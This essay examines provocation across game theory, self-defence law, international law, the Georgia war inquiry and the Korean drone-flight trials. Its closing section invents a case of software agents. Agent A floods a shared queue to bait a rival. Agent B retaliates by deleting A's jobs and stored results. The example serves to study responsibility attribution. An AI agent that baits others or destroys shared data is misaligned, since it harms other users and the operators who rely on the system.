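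The bystander stays out if its estimated chance of being attacked next is low enough. In one of the paper's examples, the threshold is 60 per cent. The attacker values the first victim and the bystander independently, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, and the first victim is the one it values more. If an attack costs the attacker 0.1, an attack on the first victim implies an 82 per cent chance that the bystander is also worth attacking, so the bystander joins the fight. If an attack costs 0.5, the chance is only 33 per cent, and the bystander stays out.

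When attacking is costly, an attack alarms the bystander less, because it suggests that the attacker had an unusually strong reason to choose this victim. A higher cost can therefore make an attack more likely. In one example, the chance of an attack on the first victim can jump from zero to about 94 per cent as the cost rises past 0.25, because the attacker no longer has to fear joint resistance.

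The model does not include provocation, but it suggests how provocation might affect a bystander. A provocateur who has been attacked wants others to think they will be attacked next. Evidence that it provoked the attack gives them a reason to doubt this, since the attacker may have had a grievance against the provocateur alone. The two sides will therefore offer competing explanations of the attack. Che and colleagues call the attacker's explanation particularising and the victim's systemic. Their historical examples include Hitler's claims about ethnic Germans in the Sudetenland, which made an early step in a much larger campaign look like a limited dispute.

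### Should a rational observer discount the blow?

If observers know that provocateurs exist, they should treat a first blow as weaker evidence of aggression. How much weaker depends on how common baiting is. Suppose, as an invented example, that one potential target in five is an aggressor who will strike anyway, and the rest strike only when baited, and then only 70 per cent of the time. Observers see the blow but not what came before it. If states bait their opponents in 5 per cent of disputes, a state that strikes first has an 88 per cent chance of being an aggressor. That chance falls to 42 per cent if they do so in half of all disputes, and to 26 per cent if they always do so, which is only slightly above the 20 per cent that observers would have assumed before the blow.

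Suppose observers help the victim only when the attacker is more likely than not to be an aggressor. They would stop helping once baiting occurred in more than about 36 per cent of disputes, so baiting is most profitable when it is rare. But observers would then be wrong to disregard who struck first, because most victims would be innocent and genuine aggressors would learn that they could attack without anyone helping the victim.

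In Malis's model, the domestic actor discounts an attack that may have been provoked, but still supports the leader because the war will reach it whether or not it mobilises. A distant ally or a neutral state can stay out, so it has much more reason to care who started the conflict. Malis's result therefore applies better to a country's own voters and legislature than to foreign observers.

Late detection also protects the provocateur. In the payoff condition, d is the chance that observers detect the provocation while they can still withhold their support. Suppose investigators eventually expose 60 per cent of provocations, but only a quarter of those discoveries come early enough. Then d is 0.15, and baiting benefits the provocateur in the original example with q = 0.7. If every discovery came in time, the provocateur would lose 1.84 on average. In August 1964, Congress authorised the use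 of force only three days after the reported second attack.

Even discovering a provocation early may not reveal what the provoking party intended. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* that a low-level commander or an ally may act more aggressively than a country's leaders wanted.

Some observers know about the provocation and still side with the provocateur, as in Birmingham. If only half the observers who detect a provocation withdraw their support, the highest risk of detection the provocateur can tolerate doubles from 0.22 to about 0.45. This limit is lower for a provocateur that will need help again. It falls to 0.13 if exposure also reduces the provocateur's payoff by 5 through lost support in later disputes.

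Finally, an observer may have promised to help before knowing how the fight would start. Che and colleagues find that a collective-defence treaty can make an observer join a fight it would otherwise stay out of, because breaking the promise would harm it. This deters aggressors, but if the treaty also covers attacks that the victim provoked, it guarantees the provocateur the support that baiting is meant to win.

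## What the law says about a party that provoked the attack on it

A person under attack may normally use force to stop it. If this right had no exceptions, someone who wanted an enemy dead could taunt him into drawing a knife and then shoot him in self-defence. American criminal courts therefore refuse the defence to at least some people who provoked the attack. International law has no equally clear rule about states that provoke an attack.

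### Who started the fight

In American criminal law, the *initial aggressor* in a fight generally can't claim self-defence against the other person's response. Suppose Ann swings a bat at Ben and he knocks her down to protect himself. His blow is lawful, so she has no right to hit him back.

*Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense* (Robinson, 1985) surveyed the state laws of the time. Under most of the aggressor rules, a provoker who stopped fighting and made this clear regained the right to use force in self-defence if the opponent kept attacking. In Iowa, a provoker can also regain this right without withdrawing if the other person's response is greatly disproportionate and makes the provoker reasonably fear death or injury, according to a jury instruction reproduced in Law of Self Defense's *Iowa J.I. Crim. § 400.14* (2018). Robinson criticises states that have no such exception.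 In his example, a passenger pushes someone aside to board a bus first, and the other person responds by shooting. Read literally, many aggressor laws would leave the passenger with no right to fight back.

A provocateur often uses no force before the attack, and courts disagree about whether an insult can make someone the aggressor. In *State v. Riley* (1999), the Washington Supreme Court said that words alone can't. It reasoned that an aggressor's opponent may lawfully use force, whereas nobody may attack a person merely for speaking. One judge, Talmadge, rejected this reasoning and imagined a white supremacist who shouts racial insults at the funeral of a black civil rights leader, then draws a gun and kills several mourners when they rush at him. Under the majority's rule, the man could claim self-defence.

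Ferzan (2013) argues in *Provocateurs* that the majority confused two questions. The man can be wrong to shoot the mourners even if they are wrong to attack him.

### Purpose and fault

The American Law Institute published the Model Penal Code, a model statute that many states have partly copied, in 1962. Section 3.04(2)(b)(i), which Open Casebook reproduces, removes the right to use deadly force from anyone who provoked the attack "in the same encounter" with the purpose of causing death or serious injury. The exclusion is narrow. A man who provokes a punch so that onlookers will take his side has a different purpose, so he may still defend his life if his opponent unexpectedly tries to kill him. The exclusion also doesn't cover provocations from earlier encounters.

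Some other rules based on purpose are broader. Under the Oregon Legislature's *UCrJI No. 1109* (2009), a person who provokes an attack in order to cause any physical injury loses the right to use even non-deadly force. The Texas instruction in Law of Self Defense's *Criminal Pattern Jury Charges* (2015) requires that the defendant's words or acts caused the attack, that they were reasonably calculated to do so, and that the defendant wanted a pretext for inflicting harm.

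Under a rule based on fault, a person can lose the right to claim self-defence without having wanted a fight. A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held in 1973 that only people "free from fault in the difficulty" may kill in self-defence. In 1931 a South Carolina court approved a jury instruction that denied the defence to anyone whose language was offensive enough to be likely to start a fight. Wisconsin's statute denies the defence for unlawful conduct likely to provoke an attack, although someone in danger of death or great bodily harm may still resist.

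Whether a court applies a purpose test or a fault test can decide a case. In a 1963 Arizona case, a man returned to a clubroom where he had argued over a dice game and killed the other player in the fight that followed. The trial court treated his return as a provocation. The state's supreme court reversed the conviction, holding that a person loses the right of self-defence only by an act "willingly and knowingly calculated to lead to conflict". Under a strict fault rule, his return might have been enough to lose him that right.

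Fault rules deny self-defence to more provocateurs, but they can also deny it to people who were only exercising their rights. Robinson gives the example of a man whose choice of house paint enrages his neighbour. Ferzan imagines a bully who tells a woman that he will shoot her if she leaves her house. She can foresee the attack, but if that removed her right to resist it, anyone could control where other people go by threatening them.

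Some states compromise by allowing "imperfect self-defence", which reduces murder to manslaughter when the killer was partly to blame for the fight. Robinson objects that this treats a careless provoker the same as one who knew the risk.

### Punishing the shot or the taunt

Robinson would let provocateurs claim self-defence for the final act but punish them for the earlier act that made it necessary. He compares a provocateur to a man who starts a forest fire to get an excuse to burn down his enemy's farm as a firebreak. Once the fire threatens a town, everyone should want the firebreak, whoever started the fire. If the man had no defence for burning the farm, he would have less reason to save the town, and the farmer could lawfully stop him. A neighbour who helped him burn the farm would be acting lawfully while he committed a crime. Robinson would instead convict him for starting the fire,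 and the seriousness of the crime would depend on what he intended or foresaw when he started it.

In *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, Alexander (2013) also judges each act by the person's state of mind at the time, and sees no remaining theoretical problem. *What Should We Say We Say about Contrived 'Self-Defense' Defenses?* recommends new laws against manipulating someone into attacking, while leaving the claim of self-defence intact. Christopher (2017) writes in *Exculpation as Inculpation* that most theorists prefer some version of this approach, although courts usually bar the defence.

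Ferzan sides with the courts. She argues that people who knowingly create an unjustified risk of being attacked can't complain about the attack, and so lose the right to defend themselves against it. The attacker still acts wrongly, so both sides are wrongdoers. A provocateur keeps the right to self-defence if he didn't realise the risk or had a good enough reason to take it. Even a provocateur who has lost the right may resist a kind of attack he didn't foresee.

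The hero of the film *Death Wish* (1974) is a harder case. He poses as an easy victim at night so that muggers will attack him and he can kill them. He might argue that he only gave criminals an opportunity, and that killing an attacker is lawful. Ferzan answers that his plan is unjustified from the start because he has taken over the state's job of judging and punishing criminals. She accepts that the answer might be different in a country without a working legal system.

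An invented example shows where the two theories diverge. Carl knows that Dan carries a knife and loses his temper if anyone mocks his dead brother. Carl mocks the brother, Dan attacks with the knife, and Carl shoots him dead because he has no other way to survive. Robinson's and Ferzan's principles seem to have these results:

| Carl's state of mind when he spoke | Robinson | Ferzan |
|---|---|---|
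| Wanted an excuse to kill Dan | The shot is lawful, but the taunt makes Carl a murderer | Carl had no right to shoot and is a murderer |
| Knew he might have to kill Dan, but didn't want to | The shot is lawful, but the taunt makes Carl guilty of reckless killing | Carl had no right to shoot, so he has no defence to an intentional killing |
| Expected only a fist fight | The shot is lawful, and Carl is at most guilty of a lesser crime | Carl may defend himself against the knife |
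| Didn't realise that Dan would be angry | The shot is lawful, and Carl is at most guilty of negligence | Carl may defend himself |

Carl is guilty of murder under both theories if he planned the killing. If he only took a risk, Robinson's result seems fairer because Robinson distinguishes recklessness from a plan to kill. Robinson also lets Carl save his own life and face punishment later, whereas Ferzan's theory requires him to let Dan stab him, which few people would do.

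But the comparison with the forest fire is weaker here, because a town benefits from a firebreak no matter who started the fire, while it is much less obvious that society benefits when Carl survives instead of Dan. Ferzan's theory better explains why Carl wrongs Dan by shooting him. Under either theory, a court has to establish what Carl expected when he spoke.

### When a state may claim self-defence

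A state's right of self-defence under Article 51 of the United Nations Charter depends on an armed attack, and not every use of force is serious enough to count as one. The International Court of Justice explained the difference in 1986, in a case Nicaragua brought against the United States for supporting the Contra rebels and mining Nicaraguan harbours. The United States claimed it was defending El Salvador and other neighbours against Nicaragua, which it accused of arming Salvadoran rebels. The court held that whether an operation is an armed attack depends on its "scale and effects", and that a mere frontier incident is not one. Sending armed bands across a border can be an armed attack, but supplying rebels with weapons is not.

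The court applied a similar test in the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003. The United States had destroyed Iranian oil platforms in October 1987, after a missile hit an American-flagged tanker, and again in April 1988, after a mine damaged an American warship. It had to prove that Iran was responsible for armed attacks, and the judges found the evidence insufficient. They accepted that mining a single warship might be enough to justify self-defence, but found that the incidents, even taken together, did not amount to an armed attack.

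The threshold is useful to a provocateur. Suppose soldiers from state A fire a few shells across the border every night, hoping that state B will bombard their barracks. Each night's shelling is illegal but may be too minor to count as an armed attack. B can protest, impose sanctions or go to the Security Council, but on a strict reading of the 1986 judgment it cannot lawfully bombard the barracks. If B does so, it has probably committed an armed attack, and A can claim self-defence.

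Some lawyers and governments would give B more freedom. Judge Bruno Simma argued in the *Oil Platforms* case that a state may use limited force against attacks below the threshold. The United States has long claimed that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence. B could also argue that the nightly attacks add up to one armed attack, a possibility that the judges in *Oil Platforms* didn't rule out. These approaches protect B from being trapped, but they make it easier for both sides to escalate over minor incidents.

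### First use as evidence

In 1974 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 3314, the *Definition of Aggression*. Under Article 2, a state that uses armed force first, in breach of the Charter, is presumed to have committed aggression, but the Security Council may decide that "other relevant circumstances" make that finding unjustified.

Some governments had wanted the first use of force to determine who the aggressor was, while others had wanted to consider what a state intended. Article 2, a compromise, allows the Security Council to consider a provocation but doesn't give the provoked state a right to strike. Under Article 5, no political, economic, military or other consideration can justify aggression. ScheerPost's *Provocation Is Not an Innocent Act* (2023), an opinion piece, considers whether American "stand your ground" laws might offer a model for provoked states. It also notes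 that people in many American states have escaped punishment for gross overreactions under those laws.

The exception for other circumstances has had little practical effect. The United Nations notes that the Security Council has rarely, if ever, used the Definition to determine whether a state committed aggression. Any of the council's five permanent members can also veto a finding against itself or an ally.

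### Whether a state can lose the right by provoking

Article 51 contains no exception for a state that provoked the attack on it. If B's bombardment is an armed attack, the text gives A a right of self-defence even if A wanted the bombardment. A loses that right if its own provocation was already an armed attack, because B is then acting in lawful self-defence, and A may not use force against that.

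Several arguments support the view that a state that provoked an attack otherwise keeps its right of self-defence. Tsagourias (2025), in *Self-Defence and Non-State Actors*, describes self-defence as a response to an armed attack "as a factual occurrence". His subject is attacks by armed groups, but the same reasoning would make the victim's earlier conduct irrelevant to whether an attack took place. The UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility also support this view. Under Article 25, a state can't plead necessity if it contributed to the emergency. Article 21, on self-defence, has no such exception, which suggests that the drafters chose not to include one.

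In the Nicaragua case, the court also considered whether the United States was really motivated by objections to Nicaragua's politics. It said such an additional motive wouldn't remove any right of self-defence the United States otherwise had. But welcoming an attack is different from working to cause it, so the judgment doesn't settle whether a provocateur keeps that right.

The opposing view relies on the general principle that nobody should profit from their own wrongdoing. In his dissent in the Nicaragua case, Judge Stephen Schwebel argued that Nicaragua should lose partly because it had come to court with unclean hands, having supported the rebels in El Salvador first. Applied to baiting, this principle would stop a provocateur from relying on an attack it had unlawfully brought about. Some writers also use the defending state's motives to distinguish lawful self-defence from illegal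 reprisal. A state that wanted the attack as an excuse for war would fail that test.

The argument from wrongdoing is weaker when the provocation was lawful. In 1946 Albanian guns fired at two British cruisers in the Corfu Channel, and Britain later sent four more warships through, partly to see how Albania would react. Two of them struck mines, and dozens of sailors died. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1949 that Britain was entitled to make the passage, because it didn't have to give up a right that Albania had unlawfully denied. The ruling didn't concern self-defence, and Britain wanted safe passage, not an attack. But it suggests that a state doesn't lose the law's protection by sending ships where it knows they may draw fire.

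The view that a provoked attack still triggers the right of self-defence fits the treaty text better and is easier to apply. It is also better for the provocateur's soldiers and civilians, who may have had no part in the plan and would otherwise have no lawful protection. But it weakens the deterrent against baiting unless someone punishes the provocation separately, as Robinson proposes for individuals. International courts can do this only if they have jurisdiction, but a country can also prosecute its own leaders, as South Korean prosecutors have tried to do over the 2024 drone flights.

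Ferzan's theory is also hard to apply to states. She objects to provocateurs who act as judge and executioner because a criminal justice system exists to do those jobs. States have no reliable police force to turn to, so a government could more plausibly say that nobody else would deal with a dangerous neighbour.

### Necessity and proportionality

Even a state with a right of self-defence may use only force that is necessary and proportionate. These limits come from customary law, the rules that states follow because they consider them binding. The International Court of Justice has applied both limits strictly.

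Force is necessary only if peaceful measures would not stop the attack. In the Nicaragua case, the court noted that the United States had begun its operations months after El Salvador had beaten back the main rebel offensive. In *Oil Platforms*, it found no sign that the United States had complained to Iran about military activity on the platforms before destroying them. A provocateur could find this test especially hard to meet, because if B is only reacting to A's shelling and would stop when the shelling stopped, A can end the fighting without using force. No international court has clearly adopted this argument for provoked attacks, but it follows from the ordinary meaning of necessity. Like the withdrawal rule in criminal law, it would require A to end its provocation before claiming a right to fight.

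Proportionality limits how much the provocateur can gain from the attack. The American strikes of April 1988 were part of a larger operation that also destroyed Iranian naval vessels. The court considered the operation disproportionate to a mine that had damaged one ship without sinking it or killing anyone. By the same reasoning, a torpedo that misses a destroyer wouldn't justify an invasion. Lawyers disagree about whether to compare a response with the damage already done or with the force needed to stop further attacks. A provocateur would prefer the second test, because it can claim that only a large war will make it safe.

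### What a provocateur can still exploit

The most useful gap in criminal law for provocateurs is the requirement to prove purpose. A provocateur who had another plausible reason for acting can say that he foresaw the attack but didn't want it. Robinson found another gap in Kentucky and Wisconsin, where the rule on deliberate provocation applied only to people who intended serious harm. Someone could therefore provoke an attack in order to inflict a minor injury, then plead self-defence for inflicting it.

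States can exploit the threshold for an armed attack by provoking through proxies. According to the United Nations, governments agreed on the Definition of Aggression only after limiting one clause to "sending" armed groups, rather than organising or supporting them. A state can therefore arm rebels who harass its neighbour without committing an armed attack under the 1986 judgment. If the neighbour bombs that state in return, the state can claim to be the victim.

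Who counts as the attacker can also depend on how far back one looks. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, Armenia and Azerbaijan accused each other of starting the fighting. *Military Action to Recover Occupied Land* considers whether a state can still claim self-defence years after another state occupied its land. Akande and Tzanakopoulos, in *Legal*, argue that it sometimes can, because an occupation that began with an unlawful attack is a continuing attack. Other lawyers reply that after years of calm, the dispute must be settled peacefully. If Akande and Tzanakopoulos are right, a state whose land is occupied may be acting in self-defence even if it fires first in a new round of fighting. Their approach prevents an occupier from gaining the legal status of victim merely by waiting, but it doesn't help a target that has suffered only insults, patrols or minor raids.

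Courts also rule too late to stop a war. The International Court of Justice did not rule on the American attacks of 1987 and 1988 until 2003. The United States stopped taking part in the Nicaragua case before the court ruled on the merits, then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance.

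## How investigators establish that an attack was provoked

Legal rules on provocation often depend on the provoking party's intent, which it has good reason to hide. The European Union's inquiry into the 2008 war between Georgia and Russia established who began the open fighting, but not whether anyone had tried to provoke that attack. South Korean judges who tried former president Yoon Suk Yeol over drone flights to Pyongyang in 2024 had to decide whether he had tried to provoke a North Korean attack that never came.

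### The inquiry into the war in Georgia

South Ossetia and Abkhazia broke away from Georgia in the early 1990s with Russian support. On the night of 7 August 2008, Georgian artillery shelled Tskhinvali, the South Ossetian capital, and Georgian troops advanced on the town. Russian forces drove them back and pushed deep into Georgia. About 850 people died in five days of fighting, and more than 100,000 fled their homes.

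That December, EU ministers appointed the Swiss diplomat Heidi Tagliavini to investigate the origins and course of the war, looking far enough back to find all its possible causes. Her mission published its findings as *Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on the Conflict in Georgia* (2009). Its members sent questionnaires to the Russian, Georgian, South Ossetian and Abkhaz authorities, interviewed officials and witnesses, and visited the sites of the fighting. They had no access to intelligence reports or to satellite images from intelligence services. They warned that their evidence was adequate for finding facts but not for court proceedings.

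The mission traced the history of the conflict back centuries without fixing a starting date, adding detail as its account approached 7 August. It treated the start of open hostilities as a separate question and concluded that they began with the Georgian shelling of Tskhinvali. Georgia claimed to have acted against a Russian invasion that was already under way, but the mission found too little evidence of a large-scale incursion before 8 August.

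The mission also doubted parts of Russia's account. Russia said that its first units entered South Ossetia and its air force began attacking at 14.30 on 8 August. The mission concluded that some Russian troops other than peacekeepers seemed to have been there earlier, and that Russian air attacks had apparently begun that morning. Georgia had also changed its explanation. At the start of the operation, the Georgian general Mamuka Kurashvili announced that the aim was to restore constitutional order in South Ossetia. The government later called his statement unauthorised and cited a Russian invasion as the reason instead.

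The mission then described the shelling as only "the culminating point of a long period of increasing tensions, provocations and incidents". That summer the Georgian and South Ossetian sides had exchanged mortar and heavy artillery fire. Russia had trained and equipped separatist forces, and had given passports to most people in both regions. The mission considered most of these grants of citizenship invalid and called the policy an open challenge to Georgian sovereignty. During the war, Russia cited these "citizens" as a reason to intervene.

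The mission judged each claim about the use of force separately:

| Claim | Finding |
|---|---|
| Georgia was defending its villages against South Ossetian attacks | Shelling Tskhinvali for much of the night was neither necessary nor proportionate |
| South Ossetian forces were defending themselves | Lawful while they were repelling the Georgian attack, but not when they attacked ethnic Georgians or fought on after the ceasefire |
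| Russia was defending its peacekeepers | Lawful at first, if Georgia had attacked them, but the campaign deep inside Georgia went far beyond defence |
| Russia was stopping a genocide | There was no genocide, and the Russian figure of about 2,000 civilian deaths later fell to 162 |
| Russia was protecting its citizens | Customary law gives no such right, and the campaign went far beyond a rescue |
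| Abkhaz forces were pre-empting a Georgian attack when they seized the upper Kodori Valley | Unsubstantiated, and the seizure was unlawful |

The finding on the peacekeepers is conditional because the mission had no independent evidence about Russia's claim that Georgian fire had killed two of them. Within a few days, Russia had exceeded the limits of defence, so Georgian forces resisting the wider invasion were acting in lawful self-defence.

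The mission concluded that it was impossible to assign overall responsibility to one side alone. It described Russia's coercive policy towards Georgia and Georgia's habit of "acting in the heat of the moment". That description fits both a Russian plan to bait Georgia and an unplanned escalation. The mission didn't choose between these explanations, and it had little basis for doing so without internal Russian documents.

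RFE/RL reported that Tagliavini told the diplomats who received the report that it was simply a collection of objective findings. Both governments used it selectively. Russian officials stressed that Georgia had opened the fighting, while Georgian officials stressed the earlier provocations and the unlawful invasion. EurasiaNet's *EU report pins blame on both Georgia and Russia for 2008 war* (2009) called their reaction "selective satisfaction". This was easy because the inquiry had answered separate questions separately, but a single verdict would have been less accurate. De Waal's *The Still-Topical Tagliavini Report* (2015) called the inquiry's report a good baseline at a time when many people were reinterpreting the war in the light of the conflict in Ukraine.

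### The drone flights over Pyongyang

A South Korean president may declare martial law only during a war or a comparable national emergency. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared it on 3 December 2024, and the National Assembly forced him to lift it about six hours later. In October, North Korea had accused the South of flying drones over Pyongyang to drop propaganda leaflets. The North threatened retaliation and put artillery units near the border on higher alert, but didn't attack.

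After Yoon's removal, a special prosecutor, Cho Eun-suk, investigated whether the flights had been meant to create the emergency. Financial News (2025) reported that his team searched premises, summoned witnesses and examined phones. In November 2025 the team indicted Yoon, his defence minister Kim Yong-hyun, and Yeo In-hyung, the head of military counterintelligence. The main charge was "benefiting the enemy", an offence that also covers harming South Korea's military interests. The team also charged the men with abuse of power.

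On 12 June 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Yoon and Kim to 30 years in prison and Yeo to 15. According to KIOS's *Ousted South Korean President Yoon given prison term for drone flights*, the judges found that the defendants had tried to provoke North Korea into armed attacks or other serious provocations. The Seoul High Court later said the defendants needed an emergency that would persuade South Korea's public to accept martial law and its army to carry it out.

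### The notes and the irregular orders

The most important evidence was a set of notes on Yeo's phone from October and November 2024. One read "The enemy must conduct a strategic military provocation", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Yoon, ex-military officials indicted for allegedly provoking North to justify martial law*. *법원 “윤, 계엄 3개월 전부터 준비”…내란죄 형량 무거워지나*, in the newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun, quotes other notes that called for creating instability or seizing an opportunity, and for choosing targets where North Korea would lose face and have to respond. The notes listed Pyongyang and two nuclear sites as targets.

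The judges who ruled in June connected these notes to earlier talk of martial law. According to The Dong-A Ilbo, Yoon had discussed emergency powers with Kim, Yeo and others at a government safe house from March 2024. That November, Noh Sang-won, a former intelligence commander who was helping Kim prepare, told another officer that responding to North Korean balloons could lead to martial law. *‘평양 무인기 투입’ 尹 징역 30년 선고* (김, Seoul Shinmun, 2026) describes this remark as part of the court's reasoning.

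The way Kim ran the operation also counted against him. OhmyNews' *'북한 도발 유도' 징역 23년, 윤석열 웃으며 "고생했다"* gives the fullest account of the appeal judges' reasoning. Kim went ahead even though the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military command, urged caution. The flights continued after a security problem became known and at times when North Korea was sending no balloons. Kim's side also kept the National Security Office, which advises the president, out of the operation. Some people involved began to doubt its purpose.

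Kim also looked for something stronger than drones. He told the Joint Chiefs' head of operations not to inform the chairman the next time balloons came, and to report immediately that military action was necessary.

### The balloon defence

North Korea had sent thousands of balloons carrying rubbish across the border in 2024. JURIST's *South Korea prosecutors seek 30-year sentence for ex-president* reproduces a statement in which Yoon's lawyers called the drone flights legitimate self-defence against the balloons and dismissed the link to martial law as speculation. But Yoon also claimed that he had neither ordered nor approved the flights. The June judges didn't believe him, because they saw no credible reason for Kim to hide the operation from him after the safe-house talks.

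In *"내란보다 중죄"… 특검, '평양 무인기' 윤석열 징역 30년 구형*, OhmyNews reports more specific arguments that other defendants made on appeal. Kim Yong-dae, who had commanded the drone unit, said his staff began modifying the drones in June 2024 and reported this through the normal chain of command. He pointed out that the flights had ended in November, before martial law was declared. Yeo said the court had misread his notes, which were about his attempts to explain to the minister why the military opposed martial law. He added that his command had carried on with leave and staff dinners as usual on 3 December, which he thought showed he hadn't known martial law was coming.

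Kim Yong-dae's account can be sincere without clearing his superiors, because a commander can believe a mission is directed against balloons while the minister behind it wants to start a fight. The prosecutors believed that he didn't know the purpose they attributed to his superiors, and they didn't charge him with benefiting the enemy.

The judges tested the defence that Kim was countering the balloons against what he did after they stopped. He pressed on with a strong measure, which the judges reasoned he would not have needed if he had only wanted to counter the balloons. They concluded that he was trying to make a clash more likely because North Korea wasn't providing one.

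### The appeal and what remains open

On 4 December 2026 the Seoul High Court upheld the finding about purpose but reduced the sentences to 23 years for Yoon and Kim and 10 for Yeo. It read the offence of benefiting the enemy more narrowly, requiring actual harm to South Korea's military interests rather than just a risk of harm (Shin and Lee, *Court cuts Yoon's sentence to 23 years in case over alleged plot*).

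The prosecutors had alleged four kinds of harm, and the June judges accepted three. The appeal judges accepted only one in full and another in part, according to 신, a reporter for the broadcaster SBS, in *형량 7년 줄었다…1심과 판단 달라진 이유는*. They agreed that the operation had wasted military resources and tired the troops. They rejected the charge based on danger to South Korean lives and property, because no such harm had occurred. They also treated benefiting the enemy and abuse of power as a single act, which lowered the penalty.

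The two courts also disagreed about how to treat a failed provocation. The June judges gave the defendants no credit for North Korea's restraint, and thought there might have been a clash if the Joint Chiefs, suspecting Kim's intentions, hadn't resisted his orders. The appeal judges counted the absence of a clash in the defendants' favour when setting the sentence, according to the Voice of America reporter 조 in *윤석열 전 한국 대통령, ‘평양 무인기’ 항소심서 징역 23년*. Under the appeal court's approach, the more the target holds back, the lighter the provocateur's punishment, even if the plan was the same.

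One of the three appeal judges, Min Seong-cheol, would have dismissed the case. He argued that the flights were also preparation for insurrection, for which Yoon was already on trial, so the prosecutors had charged the same conduct twice. But he agreed that the flights were meant to create the conditions for martial law.

Yoon's lawyers said they would appeal the ruling to the Supreme Court, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea court reduces Yoon's jail sentence in North Korea drone case*, and Kim's lawyers announced the same. The courts also disagree about when the plot began. The judges who gave Yoon a life sentence for insurrection in February 2026 dated it to 1 December 2024, whereas the judges in the drone case dated it to about September. If nobody planned martial law before December, the drone flights in October can't have been meant to prepare for it. The Seoul High Court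 is due to rule on the insurrection appeal in January 2027.

### How much each kind of evidence proves

**Chronology** shows who did what first. In Georgia it disproved parts of both sides' accounts but revealed little about purpose, because shelling can follow harassment whether or not the harassment was meant to provoke it. The Korean judges learned more by comparing the dates of the drone flights with those of the balloon launches, since an operation against balloons should have some connection to when the balloons flew. A mismatch is only moderate evidence of another purpose, because a government might keep flying drones to discourage the next launch. The work on the drones in June supports the defence, but Kim could have taken over a project that began for another reason.

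Military capability is weak evidence of intent. Russian troops held large exercises near Georgia until 2 August 2008, and Georgian military spending had risen from below 1 to 8 per cent of national income. Each side could present the other's preparations as a plan for war. The South Ossetian authorities began evacuating civilians in early August, which suggests that they expected fighting but not that they wanted it.

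Departures from procedure show that someone wanted to avoid scrutiny. Covert operations can require this for legitimate reasons, and Kim Yong-dae said he had recorded a crashed drone as a training loss to protect the mission. Kim Yong-hyun's instruction about the next balloons is harder to explain this way, because it removed the chairman from the decision and fixed the recommendation before there was an incident to assess.

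**Conduct after the reaction** is most informative when the target holds back. A government trying to stop the balloons can relax if they stop, but a provocateur whose target holds back has failed and must push harder or give up. Kim's search for stronger means suggests provocation, although the end of the flights in November fits that explanation less well. The evidence is weaker when the target does strike, because a state can exploit an attack that it did nothing to provoke. Russia exploited Georgia's attack by advancing far beyond South Ossetia and then recognising South Ossetia and Abkhazia as independent, but this doesn't establish that Russia provoked the attack.

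Internal documents come closest to showing purpose, though they still need interpretation. Yeo's notes date from the same months as the flights, so some may describe an operation already under way. They may also record ideas that his superiors never adopted, like some of the proposals American officials wrote in 1964. The notes are more convincing because Pyongyang appears in them as a target and the drones went there.

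A hypothetical example shows how much a conclusion can depend on one document. Suppose investigators begin with a 10 per cent chance that a suspicious operation was bait. They judge its timing to be twice as likely if it was bait as if it wasn't, and its irregular orders three times as likely. Together, these clues raise the chance to 40 per cent. Investigators then find a note calling for the enemy to attack. If they judge the note to be 20 times as likely if the operation was bait, the chance rises to 93 per cent. If the writer has a good innocent explanation, so that the note is only twice as likely, the chance rises to 57 per cent. These figures assume that the clues are independent. If one secretive minister caused both the odd timing and the irregular orders, counting them separately overstates the evidence that the operation was bait.

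Investigators rarely get such notes while the people who wrote them hold power. Tagliavini could only ask the Russian and Georgian governments for documents, whereas Cho's team could seize phones because Yoon had lost power. According to KION, Yoon's opponents passed the law creating the special prosecutor's post after they took power. This gave Yoon's lawyers a reason to call the investigation political. Outsiders can't easily assess that complaint, because the courts held most hearings in private to protect military secrets and haven't published the judgments. After the appeal ruling, a lawyer for Kim asked the court to release its judgment, and the presiding judge said he would consider it.

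## Calculating responsibility from a record of moves

The Korean investigators had to piece the drone operation together from phones and witnesses, and nobody can rerun October 2024 without the flights to see what would have happened. Both tasks are easier with software agents, because they can log every action, and an investigator who has their programs may be able to run them again from an earlier point with one move changed. To judge responsibility from the log, the investigator still has to choose which outcome to explain, how far back to look, which alternative actions to consider and a model of what would have followed them.

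### From a log to a question

In an invented case, two software agents, A and B, run jobs for rival teams on a shared computer cluster. A would gain if the cluster's operator suspended B, because that would free B's share of the machines. The log contains four entries:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | A floods the shared queue with low-priority jobs, staying within its quota |
| 9:10 | B asks A to stop, and A adds more jobs |
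| 9:20 | B deletes A's jobs and the results stored with them |
| 9:21 | An automatic alarm reports the deletion to the operator |

The outcome could be only the lost results, or it could include the delay to everyone's work before 9:20. An operator who starts reading the record at 9:15 will find only B's deletion. B could have waited, removed a few jobs or called the operator, and the deletion looks worse if one of these would have worked.

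The causal model is the hardest choice. Suppose the operator reruns B many times and finds that it deletes A's jobs in 70 per cent of runs with the flood and 5 per cent without it. That nearly proves that the flood made the difference on the morning in question, because at most 7 per cent of the deletions that follow a flood would have happened anyway. If B instead deleted the jobs in half of the runs without a flood, that share could be anything from 29 to 71 per cent, and more reruns wouldn't narrow the range. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, make the general point that several causal models can fit the agents' behaviour equally well and still give different answers about what would have happened otherwise.

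### But-for causes and actual causes

An event is a *but-for cause* of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. B's deletion passes this test, since the results would have survived if B had waited. A's flood almost certainly passes it too. Because the test is yes-or-no, it can't rank the two agents. With a long enough look-back window, the operator's decision to put them on the same cluster would also pass.

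The test fails when an outcome has a backup cause. Suppose a third agent, C, also floods the queue, and either flood alone would have provoked B. B would still have reacted if one flood were removed, so neither is a but-for cause.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of an *actual cause* deals with such cases. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, set out the original version, which has three conditions:

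1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. Under some contingency, meaning a change to other circumstances, the outcome depends on the event. The event must also still produce the outcome under that contingency, even if the steps in between keep the values they really had.
3. The event includes nothing unnecessary.

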